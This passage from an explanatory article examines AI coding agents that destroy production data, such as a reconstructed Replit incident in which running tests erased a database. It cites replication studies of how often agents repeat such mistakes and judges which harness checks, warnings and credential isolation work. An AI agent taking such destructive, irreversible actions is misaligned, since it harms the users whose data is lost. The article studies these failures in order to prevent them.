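The fourth item looks effective in both cases only because the reader already knows that the backups disappeared with the data. Grigorev hadn't expected that, and Crane describes the warning as buried in Railway's documentation. A designer who also assumed the backups would survive might have written a query that fetched only the date of the latest backup, and the command would have passed the check.

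There is better evidence that the causes named in such reports are real. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), pairing each with a version that lacked only the supposed cause. Agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the cause present, and in at most 1 per cent without it.

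At these error rates, one successful rerun would prove little about a check. If an agent makes the mistake in 18 per cent of runs, a useless check would appear to work in the other 82 per cent. There would have to be 16 harmless runs in a row before the probability of getting them by chance fell below 5 per cent. If the agent makes the mistake in 33 per cent of runs, eight would be enough.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning after each tool's output. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm still occurred when they added a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard. This supports giving the agent a specific finding, such as "this volume holds the production database", instead of a general reminder to be careful. But the researchers already knew the hazard when they wrote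 the warning, whereas a harness has to find it with a query.

### A deletion the list would miss

The checklist doesn't help if the harness doesn't recognise the command as destructive. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the user asks an agent to fix a bug in a demonstration application. The agent runs the project's tests, as programmers normally do after a change, but the tests use the production database and erase its contents. Current models lost the production data in about half the sessions.

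A longer list of destructive commands would not solve this. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule that classifies `prisma migrate reset` and `alembic downgrade base` as deletions, although neither contains the word "delete". But an ordinary test command is the same whether the tests use a temporary database or the real one.

Here the safeguard has to be in place before the agent starts work. In the matching version of the experiment, the tests used a temporary database, and the production data survived in all 15 sessions. Wang and colleagues advise developers to keep production credentials out of the agent's reach, which would protect the database even when nobody realises that a command could delete it.
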